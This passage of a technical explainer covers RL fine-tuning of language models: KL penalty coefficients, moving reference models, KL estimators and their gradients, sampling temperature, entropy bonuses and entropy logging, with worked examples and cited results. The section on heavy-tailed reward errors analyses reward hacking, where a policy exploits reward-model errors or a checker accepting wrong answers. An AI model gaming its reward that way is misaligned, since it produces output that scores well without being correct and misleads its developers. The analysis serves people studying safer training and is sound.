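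Cui and colleagues tested whether the KL penalty prevents entropy collapse by adding it to the loss with several coefficients. Entropy held steady, but validation accuracy got worse.

Shah and colleagues similarly found that lower coefficients gave higher accuracy when they trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on competition mathematics, using values of 0.05, 0.1, 0.3 and 1. In a separate test, where Qwen3-4B learned to predict the inputs and outputs of computer programs, training without a penalty beat every version with a coefficient of 0.1.

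With a coefficient of 0.1, the exact optimum of the KL-penalized objective still has near-perfect accuracy on any prompt that the reference model solves even occasionally. Its accuracy falls substantially only when the coefficient reaches about 1, so the optimum does not explain most of the accuracy lost to the penalty. A more likely cause is that a real network cannot make correct answers more probable without changing much else about its text, and the penalty applies to all of those changes. Training also stops after a few hundred steps, so a penalty that only slows learning still lowers the final score.

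The penalty is more useful when training is unstable. Large runs often save time through asynchronous training, in which a copy of the model that is several updates old generates the responses. Shah and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B this way on Countdown, a puzzle about reaching a target number by arithmetic. Training became unstable without a penalty. A coefficient of 0.005 stabilised it, as long as the program computed the penalty in one of two suitable ways.

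In *EMA Policy Gradient*, Zhang and Ba (2026) needed a small positive coefficient to keep training from collapsing when they updated all of a model's weights. They add that large-scale runs commonly keep a penalty. The evidence favours starting with a coefficient of zero when a checker supplies the reward and the responses are fresh, and adding a small penalty if generation lags or training breaks down. With a learned reward, the penalty also guards against the reward model's errors.

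Ziegler and colleagues adjusted the coefficient during training to keep the KL divergence near a chosen value. This removes the dependence on reward scale, but the temperature then changes throughout the run.

### Replacing the reference model

A developer can keep the penalty and still allow large changes by periodically replacing the reference model with the current policy. This lowers the temperature even though the coefficient stays the same. If each round of training reaches its exact target, the first round multiplies the reference model's probabilities by $e^{r/\beta}$, up to normalisation. The second round starts from that result and multiplies by the same factor again. After $n$ rounds,

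$$\pi_n(y) \propto \pi_{n-1}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta} \propto \pi_0(y)\, e^{n r(y)/\beta}$$

After $n$ rounds, the effective coefficient relative to the original model is therefore $\beta/n$. In the earlier example with four responses, two rounds at $\beta = 1$ give the same target as one round at $\beta = 0.5$, and four rounds give the same target as one at $\beta = 0.25$. Replacing the reference each round removes the limit that a fixed reference puts on the policy's total distance from the original model, and leaves only a limit on the distance per round.

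*T1* (Hou, Lv and colleagues, 2025), a report from Tsinghua University and Zhipu AI, updates the reference model gradually. The reference is an exponential moving average of the policy's past weights, so it lags behind the policy. The researchers chose this because a fixed reference could hold back reward optimisation.

Zhang and Ba work out how such a reference behaves. Suppose that at each update the average keeps a share $\eta$ of its old value, and that the reward gradient stays roughly constant. Let $\alpha$ be the learning rate (elsewhere the entropy-bonus weight), and let $\lambda$ measure how strongly the output probabilities respond to a change of weights in a given direction. Their equations imply that the penalty slows movement in that direction by the factor

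$$\frac{1-\eta}{1-\eta+\alpha\beta\lambda}$$

With a moving-average reference, $\eta$ is below 1. This slows the policy but does not stop it, so the moving reference does not by itself set a final temperature. A fixed reference corresponds to $\eta = 1$, where the factor is zero and the policy eventually stops.

The method improved results in experiments on two small models. A 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model scored 53.9% on OlympiadBench, a set of olympiad problems, compared with 50.8% for ordinary GRPO. Pass@16 improved as well as pass@1. On question answering with a search engine, a 3-billion-parameter model's average over seven datasets rose from 31.2% to 34.8%. These scores don't show what temperature either run reached.

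### Measuring the temperature that training reached

Song and Zhu (2026), in *Potential emergence in LLM agents*, tested the exponential form directly. Ordinary text generation has too many possible responses to measure the probability of each, so they used two small tasks in which Qwen3.5-9B only had to name its next move. In one, the model chose which of eight safety tests to run next, with seven options at each step. In the other, it chose the next of twelve checkpoints in a heat-conduction problem, with four options at each step. Every test and checkpoint had a fixed reward, which the prompt did not reveal.

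They trained for eight rounds of four optimisation steps each, with a KL coefficient of 0.375, and replaced the reference model at the start of each round. The nominal temperature after round eight was therefore 0.375/8, or about 0.047. After each round they sampled 4,096 answers from every starting point, which gave good estimates of the transition probabilities. They repeated the training with three random seeds.

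To find the temperature that training had reached, Song and Zhu used an identity that holds for any two distributions in the exponential family. If $a$ and $b$ are two rounds with average rewards $m_a$ and $m_b$,

$$\left(\frac{1}{\beta_b} - \frac{1}{\beta_a}\right)(m_b - m_a) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_b\,\|\,\pi_a) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_a\,\|\,\pi_b)$$

The identity follows from averaging $\log(\pi_b/\pi_a)$ under each distribution and subtracting, which cancels the partition functions. In the four-response example, going from the reference model to the target at $\beta = 0.5$ raises the reward by 0.449, and the two divergences add up to 0.897. Dividing that sum by the reward increase gives 2, the correct inverse temperature.

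The fitted temperatures were 3.04 times the nominal value in the safety task and 3.45 times in the physics task, or about 0.14 and 0.16 after round eight. Using only these temperatures, the initial probabilities and the rewards, Song and Zhu predicted how much each transition probability should have changed. Predicted and measured changes correlated at 0.76 in the safety task and 0.89 in the physics task.

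The temperatures were fitted to the same runs, so the prediction is not wholly independent. But only one temperature was fitted per task, and the same value was used for all 56 transitions in one task and all 48 in the other, over eight rounds. A correlation of 0.76 still leaves about two fifths of the variation in the changes unexplained.

The gap between nominal and fitted temperatures appears to come from too little training. At the default amount of training per round, the factor between them was close to 1 for coefficients of 1.5 and above, where the target is near the starting point. At a coefficient of 0.375, the factor also came close to 1 when Song and Zhu gave each round eight times as much training. A low coefficient puts the target further away, and four optimisation steps were not enough to reach it.

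Average reward rose in both tasks, and the entropy over destinations fell in the later rounds. In a variant of the safety task, Song and Zhu made the reward depend on the particular transition as well as on its destination. Reward still rose, but entropy no longer fell when the transition-dependent part was large enough.

They also tested whether training had arranged the states on a single scale, like heights on a slope, so that moves ran mainly downhill. They estimated each state's height without using the rewards. After round eight, the estimated heights correlated with the predicted ones at 0.86 in the safety task and 0.61 in the physics task. Their correlation with the direction of movement fell from 0.78 to 0.46 in the variant with the strongest transition-specific reward.

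The experiments support the exponential form as a good approximation to what ordinary training produces, with an effective temperature above the nominal one. The results carry over only partly to reasoning, because the model chose among a handful of short answers and sampling could reach nearly all of them. A mathematical solution can run to thousands of tokens, and most correct solutions never appear in a batch. Song and Zhu also left the advantages unscaled and subtracted an unbiased penalty from the reward, which many RLVR programs do not do.

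A developer can make the same measurement more roughly on an RLVR run. For a right-or-wrong reward, the inverse temperature is the change in the log odds of success. If accuracy on a prompt rises from 40% to 80%, the odds grow sixfold, which corresponds to a temperature of 1/log 6, or about 0.56. If the run's KL coefficient was 0.001, the policy is far from the target policy that coefficient implies.

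The KL divergence from the reference model provides a second check. Raising accuracy from 40% to 80% requires a divergence of at least 0.33 nats per response, and the exponential target achieves this minimum. If the measured divergence is 20 nats, nearly all of it comes from shifts in probability among the correct answers or among the wrong ones. Any loss of variety among the correct answers contributes to this excess.

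### When the penalty has the wrong gradient

Summing over all possible responses is infeasible, so training programs estimate the KL divergence from the tokens they sample. Let $q$ be a sampled token's probability under the reference model divided by its probability under the policy. The simplest estimator, K1, is $-\log q$. Another, K3, is $q - 1 - \log q$, which is never negative and usually less noisy. Both give the correct divergence on average. For example, suppose there are two possible tokens, with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 under the policy and 0.5 each under the reference model. K1 is 0.59 for the first token and −1.61 for the second, while K3 is 0.14 and 2.39. Weighted by the policy's probabilities, both estimators average 0.37 nats.

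A correct value does not ensure a correct gradient, and the gradient is what moves the parameters. A program can subtract the estimate from the reward as a plain number, or it can put the estimate in the loss and differentiate it. Shah and colleagues compared all four combinations, with fresh responses:

| Estimator and place | Average gradient | Result in training |
|---|---|---|
| K1 in the reward | Correct | Stable, highest accuracy |
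| K1 in the loss | Zero | Often unstable |
| K3 in the reward | Biased | Partial or complete collapse |
| K3 in the loss | That of the divergence with its two distributions exchanged, token by token | Stable, lower accuracy |

Putting the K1 estimator in the loss doesn't change the average gradient. Probabilities add up to one, so the gradient of $\log \pi$ averages to zero over tokens sampled from the policy. Even with $\beta$ set to 0.1, the term only adds noise and doesn't restrain drift from the reference model.

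K3 in the loss is the version in GRPO, and it changes the target. For responses of a single token, and without division by the standard deviation, setting the gradient to zero gives

$$\pi(y) = \pi_0(y)\,\frac{\beta}{\beta + m - r(y)}$$

where $m$ is the policy's average reward. This is not an exponential, so $\beta$ is not strictly a temperature here. With a reference accuracy of 20% and a coefficient of 0.1, the formula gives an accuracy of 0.92, while the exponential target gives 0.9998. GRPO's penalty keeps far more probability on wrong answers, and this may be part of the reason why it scores lower.

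At a KL coefficient of 0.05, putting the K1 estimator in the reward instead of the K3 estimator in the loss improved Qwen2.5-7B's scores by a relative 6% on mathematics and 19% on science questions outside the training material. The same change improved Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's scores by 16% and 4%, respectively. The Qwen model's higher scores came with lower entropy.

Zhang and Ba recommend the opposite placement for long responses. When the penalty is part of the reward, each token is penalised for all later drift in the response. They argue that this does not help over a long chain of reasoning, and that each token should be penalised only for its own divergence. In their search task, WARP, an earlier method that penalises whole responses, reached 10.6%, compared with 31.2% for GRPO. WARP is a separate algorithm, so its placement of the penalty may not be the only cause of the gap. Shah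 and colleagues limited responses to 1,024 tokens in their mathematics runs, which may partly explain why their findings differ from Zhang and Ba's.

Penalizing each token separately gives a different target from penalizing the whole response, even if the gradient is correct at every token. In the four-response example, A and C begin with one token and B and D with another. As $\beta$ approaches zero, the model learns to finish correctly after either first token, so neither is better, and their probabilities return to the reference model's 0.65 and 0.35. A and B therefore end up with probabilities of 0.65 and 0.35, compared with 0.75 and 0.25 under the whole-response target.

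The names of the settings make it easy to choose the wrong ones. Shah and colleagues list the settings that put K1 in the reward, which are `algorithm.use_kl_in_reward=True` and `algorithm.kl_penalty="kl"` in veRL, a widely used training library. In OpenRLHF, they are the `k1` estimator with the KL loss off. None of the four combinations has a correct gradient when the responses come from an outdated policy, although K1 in the reward and K3 in the loss remained stable in the asynchronous runs.

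### Heavy-tailed errors in the reward

The target distribution exists only if the partition function $Z$, the reference model's average of $e^{r/\beta}$, is finite. Rewards are heavy-tailed if the probability that a reward exceeds $x$ shrinks more slowly than every exponential $e^{-tx}$ with $t > 0$. For such rewards, $Z$ is infinite at every temperature $\beta$, so the objective has no best policy.

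Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that the penalty then fails to protect against a faulty reward. They consider a policy that almost always imitates the reference model but occasionally produces a response with an enormous score. Suppose the reference model's chance of a score above $x$ is $x^{-3}$. Raising the chance of a score above 1,000 from one in a billion to 1% adds at least about 10 to the average reward and 0.15 nats to the KL divergence. Raising the chance of a score above a million to one in 100,000 also adds at least about 10 to the average reward, but only 0.0003 nats to the divergence. The average reward can therefore be arbitrarily high while the divergence approaches zero.

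If the extreme scores come from errors in the reward model, and true quality has no such tail, the responses become no better on average than the reference model's. The same approach is impractical with normally distributed rewards, because raising the chance of a score above 1,000 to 1% would require a KL divergence of about 5,000 nats.

The proof shows that such policies exist, but it doesn't show that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues also looked for heavy tails in two open reward models, using tens of thousands of token sequences, and found that the scores mostly looked close to normally distributed. An automated search for high-scoring text found only examples that would raise the average reward little for the KL divergence they required. Producing the best example 1% of the time would have added 13 nats of KL divergence and raised the average reward by about 0.03. The search covered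 a tiny part of the possible text, so it cannot rule out rarer extremes.

Light tails are not a complete safeguard either. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality, and quality has no upper limit, lowering $\beta$ raises quality without limit. They think independence fails in practice, which would explain why earlier experiments found quality declining under heavy optimisation even though the reward models they tested had light tails.

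A checker that gives 0 or 1 keeps $Z$ finite because its rewards have an upper bound. Clipping a learned reward does the same, but it can distort the task when the real stakes are heavy-tailed, as with profits from trading shares. Even with a bounded reward, a small KL coefficient does little to prevent reward hacking. Suppose the reference model never solves a problem but has a one in $10^{20}$ chance of writing a wrong answer that the checker accepts. At $\beta = 0.1$, the target raises that chance to about 2 in $10^{16}$. At $\beta = 0.001$, the target produces the wrong answer almost every time.

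## Telling sampling temperature, KL coefficient and entropy-bonus weight apart

Three settings control randomness in RL fine-tuning, and each is called a temperature in some papers. The KL coefficient $\beta$ is the temperature in the free-energy interpretation. The sampling temperature $\tau$ divides the logits before each token is drawn. The entropy-bonus weight $\alpha$ multiplies a term that rewards the policy for higher entropy.

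| | Sampling temperature $\tau$ | KL coefficient $\beta$ | Entropy-bonus weight $\alpha$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where it enters | Divides the logits during generation | Multiplies the drift penalty, in the reward or the loss | Multiplies an entropy term, usually in the loss |
| Pulls the policy towards | Nothing directly | The reference model | The uniform distribution |
| Changes | The data | The objective | The objective |
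| Very small value | Always the likeliest token, so all responses to a prompt are the same | Optimum is the reference model restricted to the best responses | Optimum (without a penalty) is an even spread over the best responses |
| Very large value | Random tokens | The reference model, unchanged | Random tokens |

*Composable Decoding on the Probability Simplex* (2026) gives the same large-$\beta$ and large-$\alpha$ limits for a single next-token distribution. A run can use all three settings at once. Hou and colleagues, for example, sampled at a $\tau$ above 1, added an entropy bonus, and kept a KL penalty with a moving reference model.

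Papers use the same symbol for different settings. *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) writes the entropy-bonus weight as $\tau$ and calls it the temperature, while Juneja, Nathani and Wang (2025), in *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models*, use $\tau$ for the KL coefficient. One setting can also have two roles. In direct preference optimisation, which trains on pairs of better and worse responses, $\beta$ is a KL coefficient, but it also multiplies the score inside a classifier that predicts which response people prefer. *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) therefore treats $\beta$ as an inverse temperature, so lowering it raises the "training temperature". It is safer to identify a setting by what it multiplies or divides than by its name.

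### The optimum with a penalty and a bonus

With both terms present, the objective for one prompt is

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi[r] - \beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0) + \alpha H(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y)\big[r(y) + \beta \log \pi_0(y) - (\alpha+\beta)\log \pi(y)\big]$$

The penalty and the bonus both contain $\log \pi(y)$, so their weights add up. Only the penalty contains $\log \pi_0(y)$. Taking out the factor $\alpha+\beta$ and normalising, as in the derivation without a bonus, gives the optimum:

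$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_0(y)^{\beta/(\alpha+\beta)}\, e^{r(y)/(\alpha+\beta)}$$

*Revisiting Regularized Policy Optimization for Stable and Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (2026) derives the same formula for two-player games, with the estimated value of a move in place of the reward.

The entropy bonus raises the temperature to $\alpha+\beta$ and flattens the reference model by giving it an exponent below 1. The example with four responses shows both effects. Each response in the example counts as a single token, so that $\tau$ acts on the whole response.

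| Setting | A (right) | B (right) | C (wrong) | D (wrong) | Accuracy | A : B | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.150 | 0.050 | 0.500 | 0.300 | 0.20 | 3 : 1 | 1.14 |
| Reference sampled at $\tau=0.5$ | 0.062 | 0.007 | 0.685 | 0.247 | 0.07 | 9 : 1 | 0.81 |
| $\beta=0.5$ | 0.487 | 0.162 | 0.220 | 0.132 | 0.65 | 3 : 1 | 1.25 |
| $\alpha=0.5$ | 0.440 | 0.440 | 0.060 | 0.060 | 0.88 | 1 : 1 | 1.06 |
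| $\alpha=\beta=0.5$ | 0.361 | 0.208 | 0.243 | 0.188 | 0.57 | 1.73 : 1 | 1.35 |

Sampling at $\tau=0.5$ squares the reference probabilities and renormalises them. This calculation doesn't use the reward, so the most likely response gains probability even though it is wrong here.

Two runs with the same $\alpha+\beta$ can have different targets. With a total of 1, the target's accuracy is 0.40 if only the KL coefficient is nonzero, 0.57 if the two weights are equal, and 0.73 if only the entropy-bonus weight is nonzero. The bonus helps in this example because it flattens the reference model, which takes probability from the common wrong answers. With equal weights, flattening raises the reference model's accuracy from 20% to 33% before the reward has any effect.

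Real text is less favourable, because most strings of tokens are nonsense. Suppose only one in $10^{1000}$ strings of a given length is a correct solution. With a bonus and no KL penalty, correct solutions get more than half of the target distribution's probability only if $\alpha$ is below about 0.0004. A KL penalty keeps nonsense improbable, but the bonus weakens this effect. If a garbled response is a millionth as likely as a normal one under the reference model, equal bonus and KL weights make it a thousandth as likely, and there are far more garbled responses than normal ones. Hou and colleagues' policy sometimes drifted into fluent but senseless text, with a jump in entropy, so they gave such responses a reward of −1. They did not isolate the cause, and their high sampling temperature may have contributed.

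The formula assumes the bonus applies to the entropy of whole responses. Training code usually sums the next-token entropies at the positions the policy visits, and often leaves out each token's effect on the entropy at later positions. In that case, the formula is only a guide for long responses.

*Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) uses the combined objective on purpose. It splits the KL penalty into an entropy term and a term that depends on the reference model, each weighted separately. The entropy weight corresponds to $\alpha+\beta$ here. The best results came from an entropy weight between the ordinary penalty's weight and 1.

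### Tempering tokens and tempering whole responses

If every response has the same reward, the combined optimum is the reference model raised to the power $\beta/(\alpha+\beta)$ and normalised, which is the same as giving it a whole-response temperature of $1+\alpha/\beta$. Dividing the reference model's logits by $1+\alpha/\beta$ at every token gives a different distribution.

Suppose a model's first token is X with probability 0.6 or Y with probability 0.4. Ten equally likely endings can follow X, but only one can follow Y. Each response starting with X therefore has a probability of 0.06, and the one starting with Y has a probability of 0.4. Squaring these whole-response probabilities gives a total of 10 × 0.0036 = 0.036 for X and 0.16 for Y, so after normalization Y has a probability of 0.16/0.196 ≈ 0.82. Sampling at $\tau=0.5$ instead squares the first token's probabilities without regard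 to the endings, which gives Y a probability of only 0.16/(0.36 + 0.16) ≈ 0.31.

For a general exponent $\gamma$, the next token of the tempered whole-response distribution has the probability

$$\pi_\gamma(a \mid s) \propto \pi_0(a \mid s)^\gamma \sum_{c} \pi_0(c \mid s, a)^\gamma$$

where $c$ runs over all completions after the token $a$. Token sampling at $\tau = 1/\gamma$ leaves out the sum. In the example the sum is 10 × 0.1², or 0.1, after X and 1 after Y. It is large when a token leads to a few likely completions and small when it leads to many unlikely ones.

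Lowering $\tau$ can change which of two responses is more likely, whereas whole-response tempering never does. Below a $\tau$ of about 0.18, each response that begins with X becomes more likely than the one that begins with Y, although it was less than a sixth as likely before tempering.

*Long Horizon Temperature Scaling* (2023) applied a temperature to the model's distribution over whole sequences, and Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, applied the idea to reasoning. They proved that low-temperature sampling does not produce the power distribution, which is $\pi_0^\gamma$ after normalisation, and built an approximate sampler for it. The sampler picks a random position in a response, regenerates everything after it, and accepts the new version with a probability that depends on the model's probabilities for the old and new versions, each raised to the power $\gamma$. The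 method needs no training and no checker. On single attempts at mathematics, programming and science questions, it nearly matched GRPO and sometimes beat it, and its pass@k was much better.

That result would suggest that reinforcement learning mostly sharpens what a model already does. But *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test-Time Sharpening LLMs* (Talwar, Nemeth and Moss, 2026) found that such samplers don't reach the power distribution with a realistic amount of computation. In a later sampler that keeps 64 partial responses in parallel and copies the promising ones, nearly all the weight was on about eight of them within 64 tokens, and the final 64 responses had only six distinct beginnings among them. A simpler procedure, which periodically kept the partial responses with the highest probability, reproduced most of the gains.

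Talwar and colleagues then trained a model directly towards the power distribution, using the KL-penalised objective with a reward of $\beta(\gamma-1)\log \pi_0(y)$. Substituting this reward into the exponential target gives exactly $\pi_0^\gamma$ for any $\beta$. The trained model came much closer to the power distribution than the samplers did, but its accuracy gains were noisy. It beat ordinary low-temperature sampling only where the base model was already reasonably well suited to the task.

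In the four-response example, raising the base model's probabilities to a power lowers accuracy from 0.20 to 0.07, because the most likely response is wrong. Sharpening helps only when the base model makes correct responses individually more likely than wrong ones, whereas a reward can raise the probability of a correct response from any starting value above zero.

### Computing probabilities at the sampling temperature

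When the sampling temperature $\tau$ differs from 1, the responses are sampled from the softmax of $z/\tau$, not of the logits $z$. For example, three tokens with logits of 2, 1 and 0 have probabilities of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090 at $\tau=1$, but 0.867, 0.117 and 0.016 at $\tau=0.5$. The policy gradient requires the samples and the log-probabilities to come from the same distribution.

If a program samples at temperature 0.5 and records those probabilities, but computes the current policy's probabilities at temperature 1, the importance ratios are wrong before the first update. With the usual clipping bounds of 0.8 and 1.2, this error favours the token that is already most likely. The top token's ratio is 0.77, so clip-low cancels every update that would make it less probable. The middle token's ratio is 0.245/0.117, or 2.09, so clip-high cancels every update that would make it more probable.

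If a program computes both sets of probabilities at $\tau=1$, every ratio starts at 1, so the problem is harder to notice, but the gradient is biased. Suppose the response has an advantage of 1 whichever of the three tokens is chosen. The average update to each logit should then be zero. With samples drawn at $\tau=0.5$, it is instead the token's probability at 0.5 minus its probability at 1, which is +0.20 for the top token, −0.13 for the middle one and −0.07 for the last. Successful responses therefore sharpen the distribution along their path, and failed ones flatten it, even where the choice of token doesn't affect the outcome.

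Dividing the logits by $\tau$ in both calculations removes both errors, and the policy being trained is then the tempered one. In *Temperature as a Meta-Policy*, Dang, Lan and colleagues (2026) write the importance ratio this way, with the same temperature in the numerator and denominator. In *Look Inward to Explore Outward*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) give each token its own temperature, store it, and reuse it when they recompute the token's probability.

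In *Exploring Multi-Temperature Strategies for Token- and Rollout-Level Control in RLVR*, Zhuang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tested how the mismatch affects training. They sampled at temperatures that varied from token to token, then computed the update either at those temperatures or at one fixed base temperature. Using the sampling temperatures in the update gave better performance and more stable training, especially early on, when gradients were large. They tested only a 1.5-billion-parameter model.

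Developers can check whether a training library such as veRL or Hugging Face's TRL applies the sampling temperature $\tau$ when it computes log-probabilities. They give the trainer one fixed response and change the configured $\tau$. If the log-probabilities stay the same, the library computes them at $\tau=1$. Top-p sampling, which excludes the least likely tokens, also makes the sampling distribution differ from the one the trainer uses, and dividing the logits by $\tau$ does not fix this.

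### Choosing a fixed sampling temperature

GRPO learns only from differences between the responses in a group. If the sampling temperature $\tau$ is too low, the responses are nearly the same and often all correct or all wrong. If it is too high, few are correct.

In *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report*, He, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained an early version of their 32-billion-parameter model on mathematics twice, once at a sampling temperature of 1.0 and once at 0.6. They tested both versions at 0.6 on problems from AIME 2025, an American school competition. The model trained at 0.6 learned more slowly and eventually stopped improving. They report that at such a low temperature, entropy either starts very low or falls to near zero within about 100 steps. They suspect that when a group's responses are too similar, the update concentrates on the few tokens that most of them share. They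 also report that high-temperature sampling lowers test accuracy in the early steps but leads to larger gains later.

Part of the entropy gap existed before training, because both runs started from the same weights and a lower $\tau$ makes any distribution less random. For example, the logits 2, 1 and 0 give an entropy of 0.83 nats at $\tau=1$ and 0.56 nats at $\tau=0.6$. Both runs also had an entropy bonus that switched on whenever entropy fell to 0.2 nats, so the bonus may have been stronger in the cooler run. The bonus should have narrowed the gap, so the direction of the result is still believable.

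Other comparisons also favour temperatures of 1 or slightly more. Hou and colleagues trained a 14-billion-parameter model at four temperatures, and it scored 19.1% on AIME problems at 0.9, 29.0% at 1.1, 29.3% at 1.2 and 24.3% at 1.3. Training at 1.0 or below often collapsed after a few steps. They think that a model that has begun to repeat itself at a low temperature rarely produces a coherent response from which it could recover. Excluding very unlikely tokens cut the score at 1.2 from 29.3% to 11.5%, although it should make sampling at high temperatures safer.

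Zhou, Li and colleagues found smaller differences. Their 4-billion-parameter model averaged 37.6% over six mathematics benchmarks when trained at a temperature of 0.6, 38.5% at 1.0 and 39.6% at 1.2. In the runs of Dang and colleagues, temperatures of 0.9, 1.2 and 1.5 gave averages of 42.0%, 41.6% and 42.6%, with no clear trend. A value between 1.0 and 1.2 is a reasonable starting point, and values well below 1 carry the clearest risk.

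### Scheduled and learned sampling temperatures

The best temperature may change as the model becomes more certain, so several groups vary $\tau$ during training. Liao, Xi and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Efficiency and Exploration in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, adjust it to hold the measured entropy near its initial value $H_{\text{init}}$. If the current entropy is $H_t$ and the vocabulary has $V$ tokens, the next temperature is

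$$\tau_{t+1} = \tau_t\left(1 + \frac{\tau_t \log(H_{\text{init}}/H_t)}{\log V + \log\log V}\right)$$

With a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, halving the entropy raises $\tau$ from 1 to about 1.05. The formula assumes that one token has most of the probability and the others are about equally unlikely.

Zhuang and colleagues vary $\tau$ within a response, using a higher value at tokens where the model is uncertain and a lower one elsewhere. They identify the uncertain tokens with a threshold based on the entropies of recent tokens.

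The other two methods learn the temperature from the reward. TAMPO, the method of Dang and colleagues, chooses one of ten temperatures between 0.6 and 1.5 for each training step. After the step, it computes how likely each response would have been at every candidate temperature, without generating extra responses. It then favours the temperatures that make responses with positive advantages more likely. Zhou, Li and colleagues add a small network that uses the model's internal state at each token to decide whether to change $\tau$ and, if so, to what value. They train it with the same reward as the model.

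The table compares each method with training at a fixed temperature. For the two learned methods, that temperature is the one with the best pass@1, and for the others it is 1.0. Each cell gives pass@1, then pass@k, in per cent.

| Method | Test | Fixed $\tau$ | Varying $\tau$ | $k$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liao and colleagues, 1.5B model | Average of four benchmarks | 51.2 / 79.8 | 51.4 / 81.8 | 16 |
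| Zhuang and colleagues, 1.5B model | AIME 2024 | 18.0 / 54.8 | 23.5 / 55.4 | 256 |
| Same | AIME 2025 | 9.9 / 51.7 | 11.5 / 40.5 | 256 |
| Dang and colleagues, 1.5B model | Average of five benchmarks | 42.6 / 62.1 | 44.5 / 63.8 | 8 |
| Zhou, Li and colleagues, 4B model | Average of several benchmarks | 39.6 / 68.2 | 40.9 / 73.5 | 8 |

The evidence is cleanest for the schedule of Liao and colleagues, who repeated each run three times and tested every model at a temperature of 1. Their schedule barely changed accuracy but raised pass@16 by two points. An entropy bonus in the same set-up lowered both.

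TAMPO's advantage is less certain. It beat the best fixed temperature by 1.9 points, but changing its settings affected its score by more than that. Averaging over more past steps reduced the score from 44.5% to 41.6%, and always choosing the top-rated temperature reduced it to 40.9%, below every fixed temperature tested. When Zhou, Li and colleagues ran TAMPO on their two models, its average accuracy on both was lower than with a fixed temperature of 1.2.

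The evaluation tested each model with the temperature strategy used in its training, so the learned temperatures also affected sampling during the test. The improvement reported for learned temperatures could therefore come from better weights, better sampling at test time, or both.

The AIME 2025 row shows that varying $\tau$ can raise accuracy while reducing the range of problems solved. Zhuang and colleagues attribute the drop in pass@256 to the model losing solutions it had rarely found before.

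### Mistakes that the shared word encourages

- *A higher $\tau$ in training keeps the weights diverse.* Training can cancel the effect by spreading the logits further apart. If a run at $\tau=1.2$ settles on a 3 to 1 split between two correct answers, the same weights sampled at $\tau=1$ give 3.7 to 1. In the runs of Liao and colleagues, the schedule kept raising $\tau$ to hold entropy steady, so the weights themselves were becoming sharper. Hotter sampling can still help indirectly, by bringing more kinds of correct response into the batch, and their higher pass@16 at a temperature of 1 suggests that it did. Putting a temperature into the weights themselves takes separate training, for which *Internalize the Temperature* (2026) proposes self-distillation, where a model learns from its own modified outputs.
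- *With $\beta=0$, the model samples at zero temperature.* The objective then has zero temperature, but generation still uses $\tau$.
- *A larger $\beta$ means more entropy.* It means less distance from the reference model, so if that model is already nearly certain, a large $\beta$ keeps the policy that way.
- *Equal values have comparable effects.* The sampling temperature is a pure number, but $\beta$ and $\alpha$ are amounts of reward per nat, so only those two depend on the scale of the reward.

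## Measuring entropy during training

Training programs report policy entropy as a single number per step but compute it in different ways, so two programs can give different values for the same model. A run's entropy curve can also move because the prompts, response lengths or sampling temperature changed.

### A procedure for logging policy entropy

1. Choose a fixed set of prompts, for example several hundred drawn at random from the training data.
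2. Generate responses with the current policy at a fixed sampling temperature, normally 1, without top-p sampling.
3. At every position in each response, compute the probabilities of all tokens in the vocabulary and sum $-p \log p$.
4. Average over the response tokens, leaving out the prompt.
5. Repeat at regular intervals and compare each value with the one from before training.

Jin, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, sampled 1,000 training prompts and measured a starting entropy of 0.366 nats for Qwen2.5-Math-7B. During training, most programs measure entropy on the current batch instead, as *HEALing Entropy Collapse* (2026) does. This requires no extra sampling, but the entropy curve then reflects changes in the prompts as well as the model. *Stabilizing Knowledge, Promoting Reasoning* (2025) found that average entropy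 varies widely between prompts, and even between responses to the same prompt. The order of the prompts can also create a trend. Cao, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Semantic and Token Entropy for LLM Reasoning*, train first on prompts that the model answers consistently and later on those where its answers vary, so batch entropy could rise between stages even if the model stayed the same.

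If a program makes several updates per batch, the responses come from a slightly older policy. *Beyond the 80/20 Rule* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) still calculates entropy with the policy being trained. This measures the current policy's uncertainty at positions in the older policy's responses, which may include continuations of mistakes that the current policy no longer makes.

Taking $-\log \pi$ of only the sampled token takes less computation than the exact sum in step 3. This estimate is correct on average but noisy. For the probabilities 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090, the entropy is 0.83 nats, while the estimate is 0.41, 1.41 or 2.41, depending on which token is sampled. The noise mostly averages out over a large batch, but the estimate at a single position is unreliable. *Entropy-Aligned Decoding of LMs for Better Writing and Reasoning* (2026) uses exact sums along sampled text to reduce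 this noise, and found that two to four continuations were enough for a stable estimate.

The sampled estimate is also wrong on average if the tokens come from an older policy. Suppose the older policy gave two tokens probability 0.5 each and the current one gives them 0.9 and 0.1. Entropy has fallen from 0.69 to 0.33 nats, but averaging the current policy's $-\log \pi$ over the older policy's tokens gives 1.20. The exact sum gives 0.33 whichever token the older policy drew.

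Step 4 can also be done in two ways. *Understanding and Preventing Entropy Collapse in RLVR with On-Policy Entropy Flow Optimization* (2026) averages within each response first and then over responses. The other way is to average over all tokens at once, which gives long responses more weight. If one response has 100 tokens with an average entropy of 0.5 nats and another has 900 tokens with an average of 0.1 nats, the first method gives 0.30 nats and the second gives 0.14. If the longer responses have lower entropy, the token average falls as they get longer, even if the average within each response stays the same.

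Many programs divide the logits by $\tau$ before computing entropy, so lowering $\tau$ lowers the measured entropy even when the weights stay the same. If $\tau$ changes during a run, as it does under Liao and colleagues' schedule, a second entropy curve computed at $\tau = 1$ is needed to show whether changes in the weights are making the model's output distribution sharper.

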